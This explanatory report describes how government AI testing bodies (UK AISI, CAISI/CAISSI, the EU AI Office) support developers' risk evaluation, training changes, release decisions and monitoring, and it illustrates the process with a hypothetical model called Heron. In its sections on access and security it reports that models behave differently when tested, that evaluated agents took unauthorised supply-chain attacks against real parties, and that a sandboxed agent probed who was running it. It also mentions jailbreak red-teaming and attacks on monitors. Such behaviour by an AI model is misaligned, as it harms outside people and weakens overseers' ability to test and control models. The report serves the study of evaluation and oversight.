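# Government support for AI developers' risk evaluation, training changes, release decisions and monitoring

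## What developers must assess, and what government help means

General-purpose AI models can write text, computer code and step-by-step plans for almost any task, including harmful ones. The companies that train these models (developers) also decide whether and how to release them, so they have to work out what damage each new model could do and what would limit it. Since 2023, several governments have set up technical bodies that help with this work by testing models, publishing methods and reporting weaknesses to developers. The main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a testing centre in the US Commerce Department (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026) and the European Union's AI Office. Neither the British nor the American body can itself forbid a release. The EU AI Office also enforces law, so it combines support with regulation.

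### One model, four tasks

A developer preparing to train its largest model yet starts with risk evaluation, which means testing what harmful things the model can do or tends to do, and judging how likely and how serious the harm would be. Capabilities and tendencies need different tests. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) separates evaluations of dangerous capability from evaluations of alignment, which test whether a model is inclined to apply its abilities harmfully. The paper's cautious rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves.

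Before Heron exists, the developer tests older, weaker models and forecasts Heron's abilities from their scores. It then tests Heron at intervals during training. To decide what to test for, its staff write threat models, which describe who could cause which harm with Heron, and by what steps. One is about a criminal gang with little technical skill that wants to break into a company's network. The gang must find a flaw, write code to exploit it and then move from machine to machine. The developer turns each of those steps into a test.

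Heron stalls at the second step on its own, but it gets to the end when given a command line, better instructions and a few hundred attempts. Drawing out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation. The higher result is the one that counts, because the gang would try just as hard. Developers can easily stop too early. Shevlane and colleagues recall that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps significantly improved its performance.

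The developer's second task is to change the training. The people who train Heron receive the result and can study why the ability emerged, alter the data or the method, or settle for a smaller model. A bad enough result is a reason to pause the run. Heron's developer removes some attack code from the training data and trains the model to refuse requests for help with break-ins. Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use, such as these trained refusals, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and account checks.

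Developers need to measure whether such changes hold. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on data filtering in open-weight protein models, whose weights anyone can download. The filtering was effective and selective, but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning, in which a user trains the model further. So Heron's developer runs its evaluations again on the changed model. The developer can still mislead itself, because if the training team has seen the test questions, a better score may show only that Heron has learned them. Shevlane and colleagues likened the deliberate version of this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal and suggested keeping some tests private. The strictest kind of private test is a held-out test, which an outside tester keeps from the developer.

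Suppose the retrained Heron refuses plain requests but still gives way to a persistent attacker one time in fifty. The third task, pre-deployment assessment, is to judge before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable under the planned conditions. The answer depends heavily on those conditions. One in fifty may be tolerable if the only customers are vetted security firms whose accounts the developer watches, but not if anyone can download the model. Developers therefore often change the release plan as a result of the assessment.

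Real assessments also tend to be inconclusive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, although it had not shown that they would. Each company had to decide for itself how much doubt to accept. According to the report, no established mechanism exists for checking such decisions before release.

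The developer releases Heron first to two hundred vetted customers, then to more as evidence accumulates. It now has a fourth task, post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting and acting on evidence about the model's use, failures and effects. Within a month, its staff notice users cutting an attack into harmless-looking pieces and spreading them over several accounts. The threat model had assumed a single account. The evaluators write a new test, the release team tightens the account checks, and the team planning Heron's successor gets new examples to train against. If the developer later connects Heron to a web browser, it needs to evaluate that combination before launch too. Letting its own engineers write code with Heron is also a kind of deployment, and Shevlane and colleagues thought such internal use could require its own evaluation.

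They called their version of this loop an ambitious blueprint, and that description still fits. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well these practices reduce risk in the real world, partly because incident reporting is sparse. They also found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models now more often distinguish tests from ordinary use and behave differently when tested. If this made Heron's first evaluation wrong, the error would affect the training changes, the release decision and the choice of what to monitor.

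### What a company lacks

None of these tasks strictly requires a government. Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for evaluation inside the company, because its researchers know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders who can only send it requests. The argument for government help is that it can supply what those researchers cannot get or have little reason to look for.

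Some of the information developers need to assess risks is secret. Heron's developer can guess which step of a weapons project defeats most amateurs, but a defence laboratory may know the answer and be unable to publish it. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) suggests that government institutes benefit from sensitive information that other agencies would not give to a private body. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses CAISSI, which develops its test methods with the US defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, provides for a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. A model that meets a secret threshold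 in that assessment becomes a "covered frontier model".

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch an error. A developer may similarly have to act on a verdict without being able to examine the reasons for it.

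A developer also sees mostly its own models. It can buy access to rivals' released products but not to models still in development. Swapping results directly is risky because, as Shevlane and colleagues warned, a company that learns it is behind may rush its own release and cut safety work to catch up. A public body can test several rivals' models without competing with any of them. The UK's AI Security Institute compared the cyber abilities of leading models and found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Heron's developer can use this gap for planning, since a model without account checks may match Heron's current abilities in about half a year.

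Government help can also include expertise in attacking models. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) describes four UK AISI experts sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax, which it had at first refused to do. The institute's red team, staff who act as attackers, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, and the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Those gaps are good evidence that developers' own testing misses problems, but weaker evidence that only a government could find them, since the same article mentions Italian academics who used poetry to get bomb-related instructions out of a model.

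The commercial argument is the most contested. Looking for risks takes time, and finding them can delay a product. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, told the newspaper. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess models, partly because they do not depend on developers' money. But developers have their own reasons to want safe products, and some act on what the testers find. Xander Davies, who leads the British red team, said that companies try to fix the problems and report back. A company may willingly fix a flaw once someone points it out, yet still underfund the search for flaws. Voluntary help cannot reach a company that would rather not know about its flaws, because that company can decline the help.

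### What counts as support

Support here means government help that a developer may decline without legal penalty and that leaves the decision with the developer. If UK AISI tests Heron at the developer's invitation and finds a serious weakness, the testing counts as support even if the developer releases the model anyway. If an authority can compel the developer to hand over information, block the release or fine the developer for a breach, that is enforcement. This distinction is clear in law but less so in practice. Araujo and colleagues think companies gave the institutes access partly because refusing might have led to stronger measures.

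Support comes in six main forms, and they often arrive together.

- Knowledge includes briefings on threats and published guidance. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful. It has also collected current practices for monitoring models after release.
- Tools save a developer from building its own. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations.
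- Testing means that government staff examine the model themselves, sometimes before release and sometimes jointly, as the British and American institutes have done.
- Feedback is the return of the findings in a form that engineers can use. A test without it informs the government and leaves Heron as it was.
- Money mostly bypasses the developers. Grants and calls for proposals pay outside researchers, whose methods companies can then adopt.
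- Convening brings rivals, academics and foreign governments together to agree on methods. An international network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco in 2024, has published key practices for measuring and evaluating AI.

### How the institutes came about

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profits published the paper behind Heron's workflow. Researchers already tested models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, but the group also wanted tests for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They tied the results to decisions about training, release, security and what to tell outsiders. They urged policymakers to track dangerous capabilities, invest in outside evaluation, mandate external audits and write evaluation into the rules for release. Governments began with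 the recommendations that didn't impose requirements on developers.

Companies made similar promises that year in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. They promised to test new models, with their own staff and with outsiders, for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks and for the capacity to copy themselves. They also promised to work toward sharing information on dangerous capabilities with governments and one another, and to publish reports on significant new releases. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the company's best existing one. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

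Britain had already announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. It renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park. The US announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave of institutes, which were small technical bodies inside government that focused on evaluations and had no regulatory powers. They think the lack of powers helped the institutes avoid bureaucracy and political fights. Two of Shevlane's co-authors on the 2023 paper also joined the institutes. Paul Christiano went to the American one, and Jade Leung, who was at OpenAI when the paper was written, is now chief technology officer of the British one.

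The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025 and now belongs to the Cabinet Office. It says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, so it serves governments before developers. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), defended that kind of expertise by recalling that early factory laws achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them.

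Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the American institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. An executive order, covered in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), later replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, and by October 2026 the center was called CAISSI. It is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security.

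The European Commission created the EU AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, and the OECD describes the office's mandate as broader than enforcement. The Commission lists an AI safety unit within the office, and 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its full powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Since 2 August 2026, the office has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, so developers of these models who ask the office for advice are also talking to their regulator.

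## The agreements, access and staff behind government testing

CAISI and UK AISI can test a downloadable model without asking its developer. To test an unreleased model such as Heron, they need the developer's consent, because neither body has the legal power to demand access. Developers usually give that consent in a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what two parties intend to do together. The memorandum's terms largely determine what the testers can find out and whom they can tell.

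### From two developers to five

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American memoranda in August 2024, with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after release. They would also research ways to evaluate and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The two institutes had agreed that April to share information, exchange staff and develop tests for the most advanced models, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Before the end of 2024 they had jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI lists both evaluations in *Updates on AISI's work*.

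On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, a set of more than 90 policy recommendations from July 2025. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson confirming that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships continued under updated memoranda. This brought the total to five developers, and Meta was not among the companies named.

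The government has not disclosed the terms, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the renegotiation changed, but the official descriptions differ in emphasis. In 2024 the institute talked about safety risks and how to mitigate them. In 2026 NIST added that the agreements would help the government understand international AI competition. In slides for a March briefing, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for CAISI, including spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI and tracking competition with China. The subjects of the tests seem to have changed less, since CAISI was still assessing models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. But CAISI's position as a tester is now awkward, because developers take their results to a body that also promotes American AI.

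By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. That count covers work done before and after release, and may include several evaluations of the same model. UK AISI counts models. In *Artificial Intelligence: Testing*, a written answer to parliament from October 2025, the minister reported that the institute had tested over 30 since November 2023 (Narayan, 2025). He gave the same figure the following April in *Artificial Intelligence: Safety* (Narayan, 2026). The figure had probably not been updated, because the institute published results on new models between the two dates. The two counts are therefore a poor guide to which body does more testing.

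### What the two sides have to settle

If Heron's developer wants to sign next, it first has to agree on which harms the testers will look for. NIST said its tests would focus on demonstrable cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

The scope of an agreement can vary from one government to another, even for the same company. Microsoft announced agreements with CAISI and UK AISI in May 2026 and described them in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Microsoft and CAISI would improve methods of adversarial assessment, deliberately probing a system for unexpected behaviour, routes to misuse and ways it can fail, and would build shared datasets and procedures for this work. With UK AISI, Microsoft would work on evaluating high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them. UK AISI's *Partnering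 with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* adds a third subject, how conversational AI interacts with users in sensitive contexts. Microsoft mentioned nothing similar for the American agreement. If Heron were bad at handling a user in distress, a test limited to national security would probably miss it.

CAISI's memoranda provide for "privileged access" before and after deployment, according to NIST's slides, and Google DeepMind has promised UK AISI "priority technical access". Neither phrase specifies what testers receive or for how long. Testers might get Heron's weights, or only an interface for sending it requests. They might have two months or four days, although Executive Order 14409 later provided for a window of up to 30 days before release. These details affect the result, because Heron completed its simulated break-in only after a few hundred attempts and better instructions.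 Testers with a few days and a basic interface could easily report that it had failed.

UK AISI's publications show more clearly what access can include. In November 2025 it reported on alignment tests of a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In July 2026 it described attacking the monitors that AI companies run internally, which ordinary customers never see.

The developer also has to suspend some of its own rules. Companies' terms of service restrict attempts to jailbreak a model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards), but jailbreaking is a large part of the testers' work. CAISI's memoranda therefore include a waiver. Without one, the developer could close a government red team's account for abuse.

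NIST says that developers frequently go further and supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. If evaluators ask the ordinary Heron to write attack code and it refuses, they learn that the safeguards worked that time, but not whether Heron could have written the code. The version with fewer safeguards lets them measure that ability directly. They still need the ordinary version to find out how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. A company that provides only the ordinary version may get a reassuring result because the testers ran out of time before getting past them. Since NIST says "frequently" and not "always", some evaluations presumably go ahead without the modified version, but NIST has not published how many.

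Some test questions draw on secret information, which a company's staff might see if evaluators ran the tests on the company's servers. The 2026 agreements therefore support testing in classified environments (facilities and computers cleared for secret material). NIST's announcement doesn't specify whether a developer sends a copy of its model to such a site or provides access in some other way. Sending a copy would protect the government's information but expose the model's weights, which are among the company's most valuable assets.

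CAISI has started looking for technical ways to let both sides keep their secrets. In March 2026 it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for secure computation between organisations. The aim, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), is to run rigorous evaluations while the model, the data or the test questions stay confidential. If that worked for a model of Heron's size, the developer could keep its weights private and CAISI could do the same with its held-out test. The agreement covers research and does not yet offer developers a finished service.

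Until such methods exist, a developer that hands over a powerful model has to trust the tester's security, and UK AISI has had security problems. In April 2026 the institute reported that it had placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In a later and more serious case, AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. UK AISI disclosed the incident and later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). On 1 October it described the security changes it had made and acknowledged that work remained. The institute deserves credit for publishing all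 this, but Heron's developer would be right to ask how it plans to contain Heron before sending it a version without safeguards.

### Who else learns the results

CAISI's memoranda provide for sharing results confidentially, so that developers can improve their safeguards and testers can improve their methods. This has led to some fixes. According to NIST (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic both described security improvements that followed joint testing by CAISI and UK AISI. Others besides the developer also see the results.

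CAISI inherited leadership of the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the US institute set up in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Members contribute experts and equipment, develop tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises on subjects ranging from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities.

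The taskforce lets a small centre consult experts it could never afford to employ. If Heron produced a suspicious answer about a pathogen or a radioactive source, CAISI could ask a government scientist who works on that problem. Microsoft similarly says that testing for national security and large-scale public safety risks depends on expertise found only in bodies like CAISI and UK AISI and the agencies they work with. Microsoft has reasons to flatter the two governments, but it also has its own AI red team, so its view that it cannot do this work alone carries some weight.

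By March 2026, CAISI had a second type of agreement, for research and data transfer, with outside organisations such as RAND, SecureBio and the model-testing group METR. These agreements let it use private benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks that their owners have not published. More than 290 organisations had signed up through a consortium.

TRAINS also has a drawback for the developer, because one of its stated goals is to distribute findings to national security agencies for use in their own missions. The armed forces and the National Security Agency may therefore learn what Heron can do from an evaluation that helps its developer close a gap. Some of those agencies may regard the ability to break into networks as useful as well as dangerous. The American and British institutes also agreed in 2024 to share access to models, so a company that starts by dealing with one government may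 end up dealing with both. A careful developer would want the memorandum to specify who can see the raw results, who gets only a summary and whether any agency may use them for purposes other than safety. The US government has not disclosed whether the current agreements do so.

### What outsiders can see

Britain is more open about its agreements. Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence: Procurement* (2026) directs readers to the memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the government's website. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is tentative about testing. It says the collaboration "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with UK AISI through a new programme for sharing technical information.

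Google DeepMind's promises are firmer. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company will provide priority access and exchange information with UK AISI on what advanced models can do, including signs that progress is speeding up. The memorandum runs for 36 months and, like the one with OpenAI, is voluntary and not legally binding.

Google DeepMind has a separate research agreement with UK AISI. Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company has worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. The new agreement adds joint publications and shared access to proprietary models, data and ideas. One of its research topics is how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

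The British government is also a partner and potential customer of the companies whose models it tests, which raises a question about its independence. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for British departments. Google DeepMind will also try to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum and give British scientists priority access to its research tools. Anthropic is developing an assistant for the government's website. The memorandum states that participation will neither help nor harm Google DeepMind in competitions for contracts. That is a sensible safeguard against favouritism in purchasing, but it doesn't address the possibility that ministers who depend on a company's products will be reluctant to see an embarrassing test result.

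The government is also less open about who has cooperated than about the agreements. After Google DeepMind gave UK AISI early access to Gemini 3, the minister, Narayan, was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan declined to give "a running commentary" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In March Narayan (2026) gave the same reply to a question about Grok, citing commercial and security sensitivities.

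Yet in June another minister volunteered in the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The government evidently discloses access when it wants to. There may be good reasons to keep an unreleased product secret, but they weaken once the product is on sale. Continued silence also spares any company that refused to cooperate from embarrassment, which is one of the few things that might change its mind in a voluntary system.

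UK AISI has been more forthcoming. In the spring of 2026 it published cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. The institute needs OpenAI's cooperation but published this unwelcome result anyway, which is some evidence that reliance on voluntary access has not silenced the testers. However, outsiders cannot check what the institute chose not to publish, and neither government has made clear whether a developer can veto publication.

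### Whether CAISSI can do the work

The American centre is worse off in almost every respect. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News in November 2026, gives CAISSI's budget as 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. That would put the British budget at roughly 80 million dollars.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in testing capacity. UK AISI spends some of its money on other people's research, and has put its grant funding at more than 15 million pounds. CAISI can use TRAINS to borrow experts whose salaries other agencies presumably pay. But borrowed experts have other jobs, and CAISI still needs its own engineers to set up a model, run thousands of attempts and work out what the results mean.

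CAISI's budget has to cover more than testing American models, though testing frequent releases from five developers could by itself keep a larger organisation busy. By March 2026, CAISI was also evaluating Chinese models, drafting guidelines on evaluation and on the security of AI agents, and working through about 400 responses to a public consultation on agents. It was also helping to organise workshops on barriers to the use of AI in healthcare, education and finance.

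OpenAI, one of the companies with the most experience of CAISI's work, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may want better testing, or it may prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator.

CAISSI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, left the post after four days. Axios reported that the administration had pushed him out, and the Associated Press described it as a firing. Chris Fall took over, announced the May agreements and resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. Other staff have left too. UK AISI also changed directors within a year, but without a similar public dispute. Adam Beaumont signed its review of 2025, and Henry de Zoete held the post by September 2026. Turnover at CAISSI is a practical problem for developers because much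 of an agreement depends on whether the company's staff trust the people who will handle an unreleased model, and they have to rebuild that trust with each new team.

The most visible change is that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. In July 2026 it and UK AISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that the model was behind leading American closed models in cyber capability. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The halt does not seem to cover guidance, since NIST's draft guide to evaluating uplift is still open for comment.

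A developer with an agreement might hardly notice the change, because it gets its results in private. But smaller companies can no longer learn from the centre's findings about other companies' models, and outside researchers can't check its methods. It is also now hard for outsiders to tell how much work CAISSI is doing, or whether that work is still good.

The halt makes the centre's new relationship with the White House more worrying. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about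 six months earlier. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. These accounts all rely on unnamed sources, but they come from current and former officials and are consistent with one another, so the change is probably real, though its extent is less clear.

Critics fear that the White House could politicise decisions affecting cybersecurity and biological weapons, or alter or tone down the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. The administration's general approach gives critics some grounds for concern. In September President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety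 pact, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

Political influence could also work against a company. An administration in a dispute with Heron's developer might want to know about Heron's confidential failures. If the developer expects those failures to reach the president's advisers, it may be less willing to hand over a version without safeguards, even if CAISSI's evaluators are fair.

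Supporters of the move reply that the centre is of little use if nobody in power listens to it. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leadership closer to White House decision-making on AI. Others argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument is reasonable, because TRAINS depends on cooperation from larger and more powerful departments, which would find it harder to ignore a request from the White House than one from a small office inside NIST. CAISSI also has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, and a warning about Heron would be of little use if it reached the officials concerned after they had decided.

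No one has produced an example of the White House changing a CAISSI finding. This is less reassuring than it would have been in July, because outsiders no longer have published reports to check. The promised benefits had not appeared by early November either. The centre still had a budget of 10 million dollars and no permanent director.

British testers also have an accountability problem, though a milder one. In July 2026 the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked to meet UK AISI. After almost two months the meeting was still unconfirmed, and on 7 September the committee wrote to de Zoete asking for it to be arranged urgently.

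## Helping developers evaluate risks inside the company

Government testers may have access to Heron for a few days or weeks, while the developer's own evaluators work on it from early training until long after release. A mistake in the developer's method can therefore mislead the company many times. Governments can improve this internal testing without seeing the model by providing free methods, software and sample tests. The developer can use these without signing a memorandum or handing over weights, and it can keep the results private.

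UK AISI's main contribution is Inspect, its free software for building and running evaluations. NIST publishes the AI 800 series, which covers misuse risk (800-1), benchmark tests (800-2), the statistics of test results (800-3) and monitoring after release (800-4). In July 2026 the international network of government institutes completed its first best-practice guide, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore and Japan have their own guides, and use of all these tools and guides is voluntary.

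### Threat models and test tasks

An internal evaluation starts with a threat model. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of AI 800-1, recommends that the developer write it before training, using evidence from similar models already in use, and note how the model could help with each step of an attack. Heron's developer would also estimate marginal risk, meaning the risk that Heron adds to what attackers can already do. The criminal gang can already buy hacking tools, so if Heron reproduces a well-known exploit in a test, that is weak evidence of added risk.

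This template is useful, but it can't provide secret information about weapons. The draft has appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, yet NIST acknowledges that developers may not have access to the expertise they need. A briefing from someone with the right clearance could provide it, and such briefings are probably the most useful contribution a government can make to internal testing. More public evidence is available on fraud and ordinary cybercrime. The UK's AI Security Institute has developed a way to measure how text-based models can assist in three complex scenarios involving these crimes.

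Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* reports that NIST closed its consultation on the draft guidance in March 2025 and was still processing the comments. It lists no final version.

Next, the evaluators turn each step of the threat model into a task they can set safely. NIST sorts such tasks by how closely they resemble the real misuse. An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system is a close match. In biology, evaluators might measure how well a model helps someone make a harmless organism with properties similar to a dangerous one's. They can also test a single step of a longer process, or set a task that is much easier than the real one.

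Easy tasks are useful mainly when the model fails them. If Heron can't fix a simple flaw in a piece of malware, it probably can't run a whole attack. If it can fix the flaw, the developer still knows little about whether it can run the attack and needs a harder test. NIST therefore suggests starting with cheap automated tests and using more precise, more expensive ones when the first results are worrying or inconclusive.

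This approach depends on evaluators knowing which tasks are easier for a model, and NIST's own research gives some reason to doubt that they do. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced AI 800-3 in February 2026, describes how 22 language models did on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The labels may be inaccurate, or the questions that are hard for models may differ from those that are hard for people. A developer should therefore be wary of clearing Heron just because it failed one "easy" task.

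The evaluators also have to check that a task measures what they think it does. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives a procedure in which evaluators first state why they are testing, then define the ability they want to measure, then justify their choice of tasks. They should read the test questions themselves where possible, and avoid tests so easy that all strong models get similar scores. Much of this is good practice in experimental science, but a team under pressure to finish before a launch can easily skip it.

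### How Inspect puts a test together

Once the evaluators have designed a task, they need software to run it. The AI Security Institute's *Inspect* describes an evaluation as a dataset, a solver and a scorer, and calls the combination a task. The dataset is usually a table of inputs and targets, where each target is a correct answer or instructions for grading. The solver produces an answer to each input. The simplest solver sends the input to the model and collects the reply, but a solver can also ask the model to criticise its own draft or let the model use tools over many steps. The scorer compares the answer with the target.

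The AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* includes a small test of security advice. One question is how to store passwords, and the target answer is a strong hashing algorithm with salt (random data added to each password before scrambling it). The solver sends the model the question with an instruction to act as a security expert. Because a good answer could be worded in many ways, the scorer uses a model to judge whether the reply matches the target.

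A second example, closer to Heron's break-in, is a capture-the-flag exercise in which the model works on an isolated Linux machine and has to find a hidden string of text. The solver runs a loop in which the model reasons, runs a command, looks at the result and tries again. The model gets three chances to submit an answer, and the exercise ends after 30 messages. The scorer only checks whether the answer contains the hidden string.

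Heron's evaluators could replace the dataset with 40 practice networks modelled on the gang's likely targets. Because the parts are separate, they could then change only the solver. If Heron captured four flags with a plain prompt and 15 with better tools, they would know how much the tools contributed.

Inspect also logs every attempt, resumes interrupted runs and can run the same tests on several models. It executes the model's commands in a sandbox because, according to the AI Security Institute, they come directly from the agent under test and could damage other systems. A large developer could write all of this itself, but its engineers would spend time duplicating existing software.

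Evidence that developers use Inspect is limited, and the best-documented users are other testers. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, abandoned its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect. METR has built its testing platform on Inspect, and other governments have adopted it. More than 240 people have contributed code, but the announcement names no company that trains frontier models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, also mention adoption by safety non-profits.

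There are hints of wider use. The tutorial's capture-the-flag exercise is a shortened version of a test with "gdm" in its name, presumably for Google DeepMind. Developers may also use free software without telling anyone, or benefit when groups like METR test their models. But user testimonials and contributor counts don't show whether any developer's tests now catch dangers they used to miss.

Singapore also offers both software and advice. Its Moonshot tool, like Inspect, comes with many public benchmarks installed. The International Network also refers evaluators to the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, for help choosing measures, running small trials and using automatic graders. The kit also discusses which errors matter more. A company that screens job applicants, for example, might care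 most about missing strong candidates, or about letting weak ones through. Heron's evaluators would usually prefer some false alarms to a missed attack. Japan's AI Safety Institute published two guides in September 2024, one on which aspects of safety to evaluate and one on how to carry out red-teaming.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

The evaluators' first score will probably understate what Heron can do. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists ways to raise the score. Besides the command line and better instructions that Heron needed for its break-in, evaluators can give a model internet access, generate many answers and pick the best, or have several copies criticise one another's work. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A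 developer that tests with a plain prompt may therefore get the score of a much smaller model.

UK AISI turned its own practice into a checklist. Evaluators set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures and record which techniques worked and which didn't. Other teams can then avoid repeating failed experiments, and readers can judge how hard the evaluators tried, which they couldn't tell from a score alone.

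They can overdo this too. If they keep adjusting the prompt until Heron does well on 100 tasks, they may find a prompt that suits only those tasks. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends splitting the tasks into three sets. With 100 tasks, the evaluators might explore freely on three, tune their prompts and tools on 75, and keep the last 22 for the final score. They shouldn't look at those 22 until the tuning is over.

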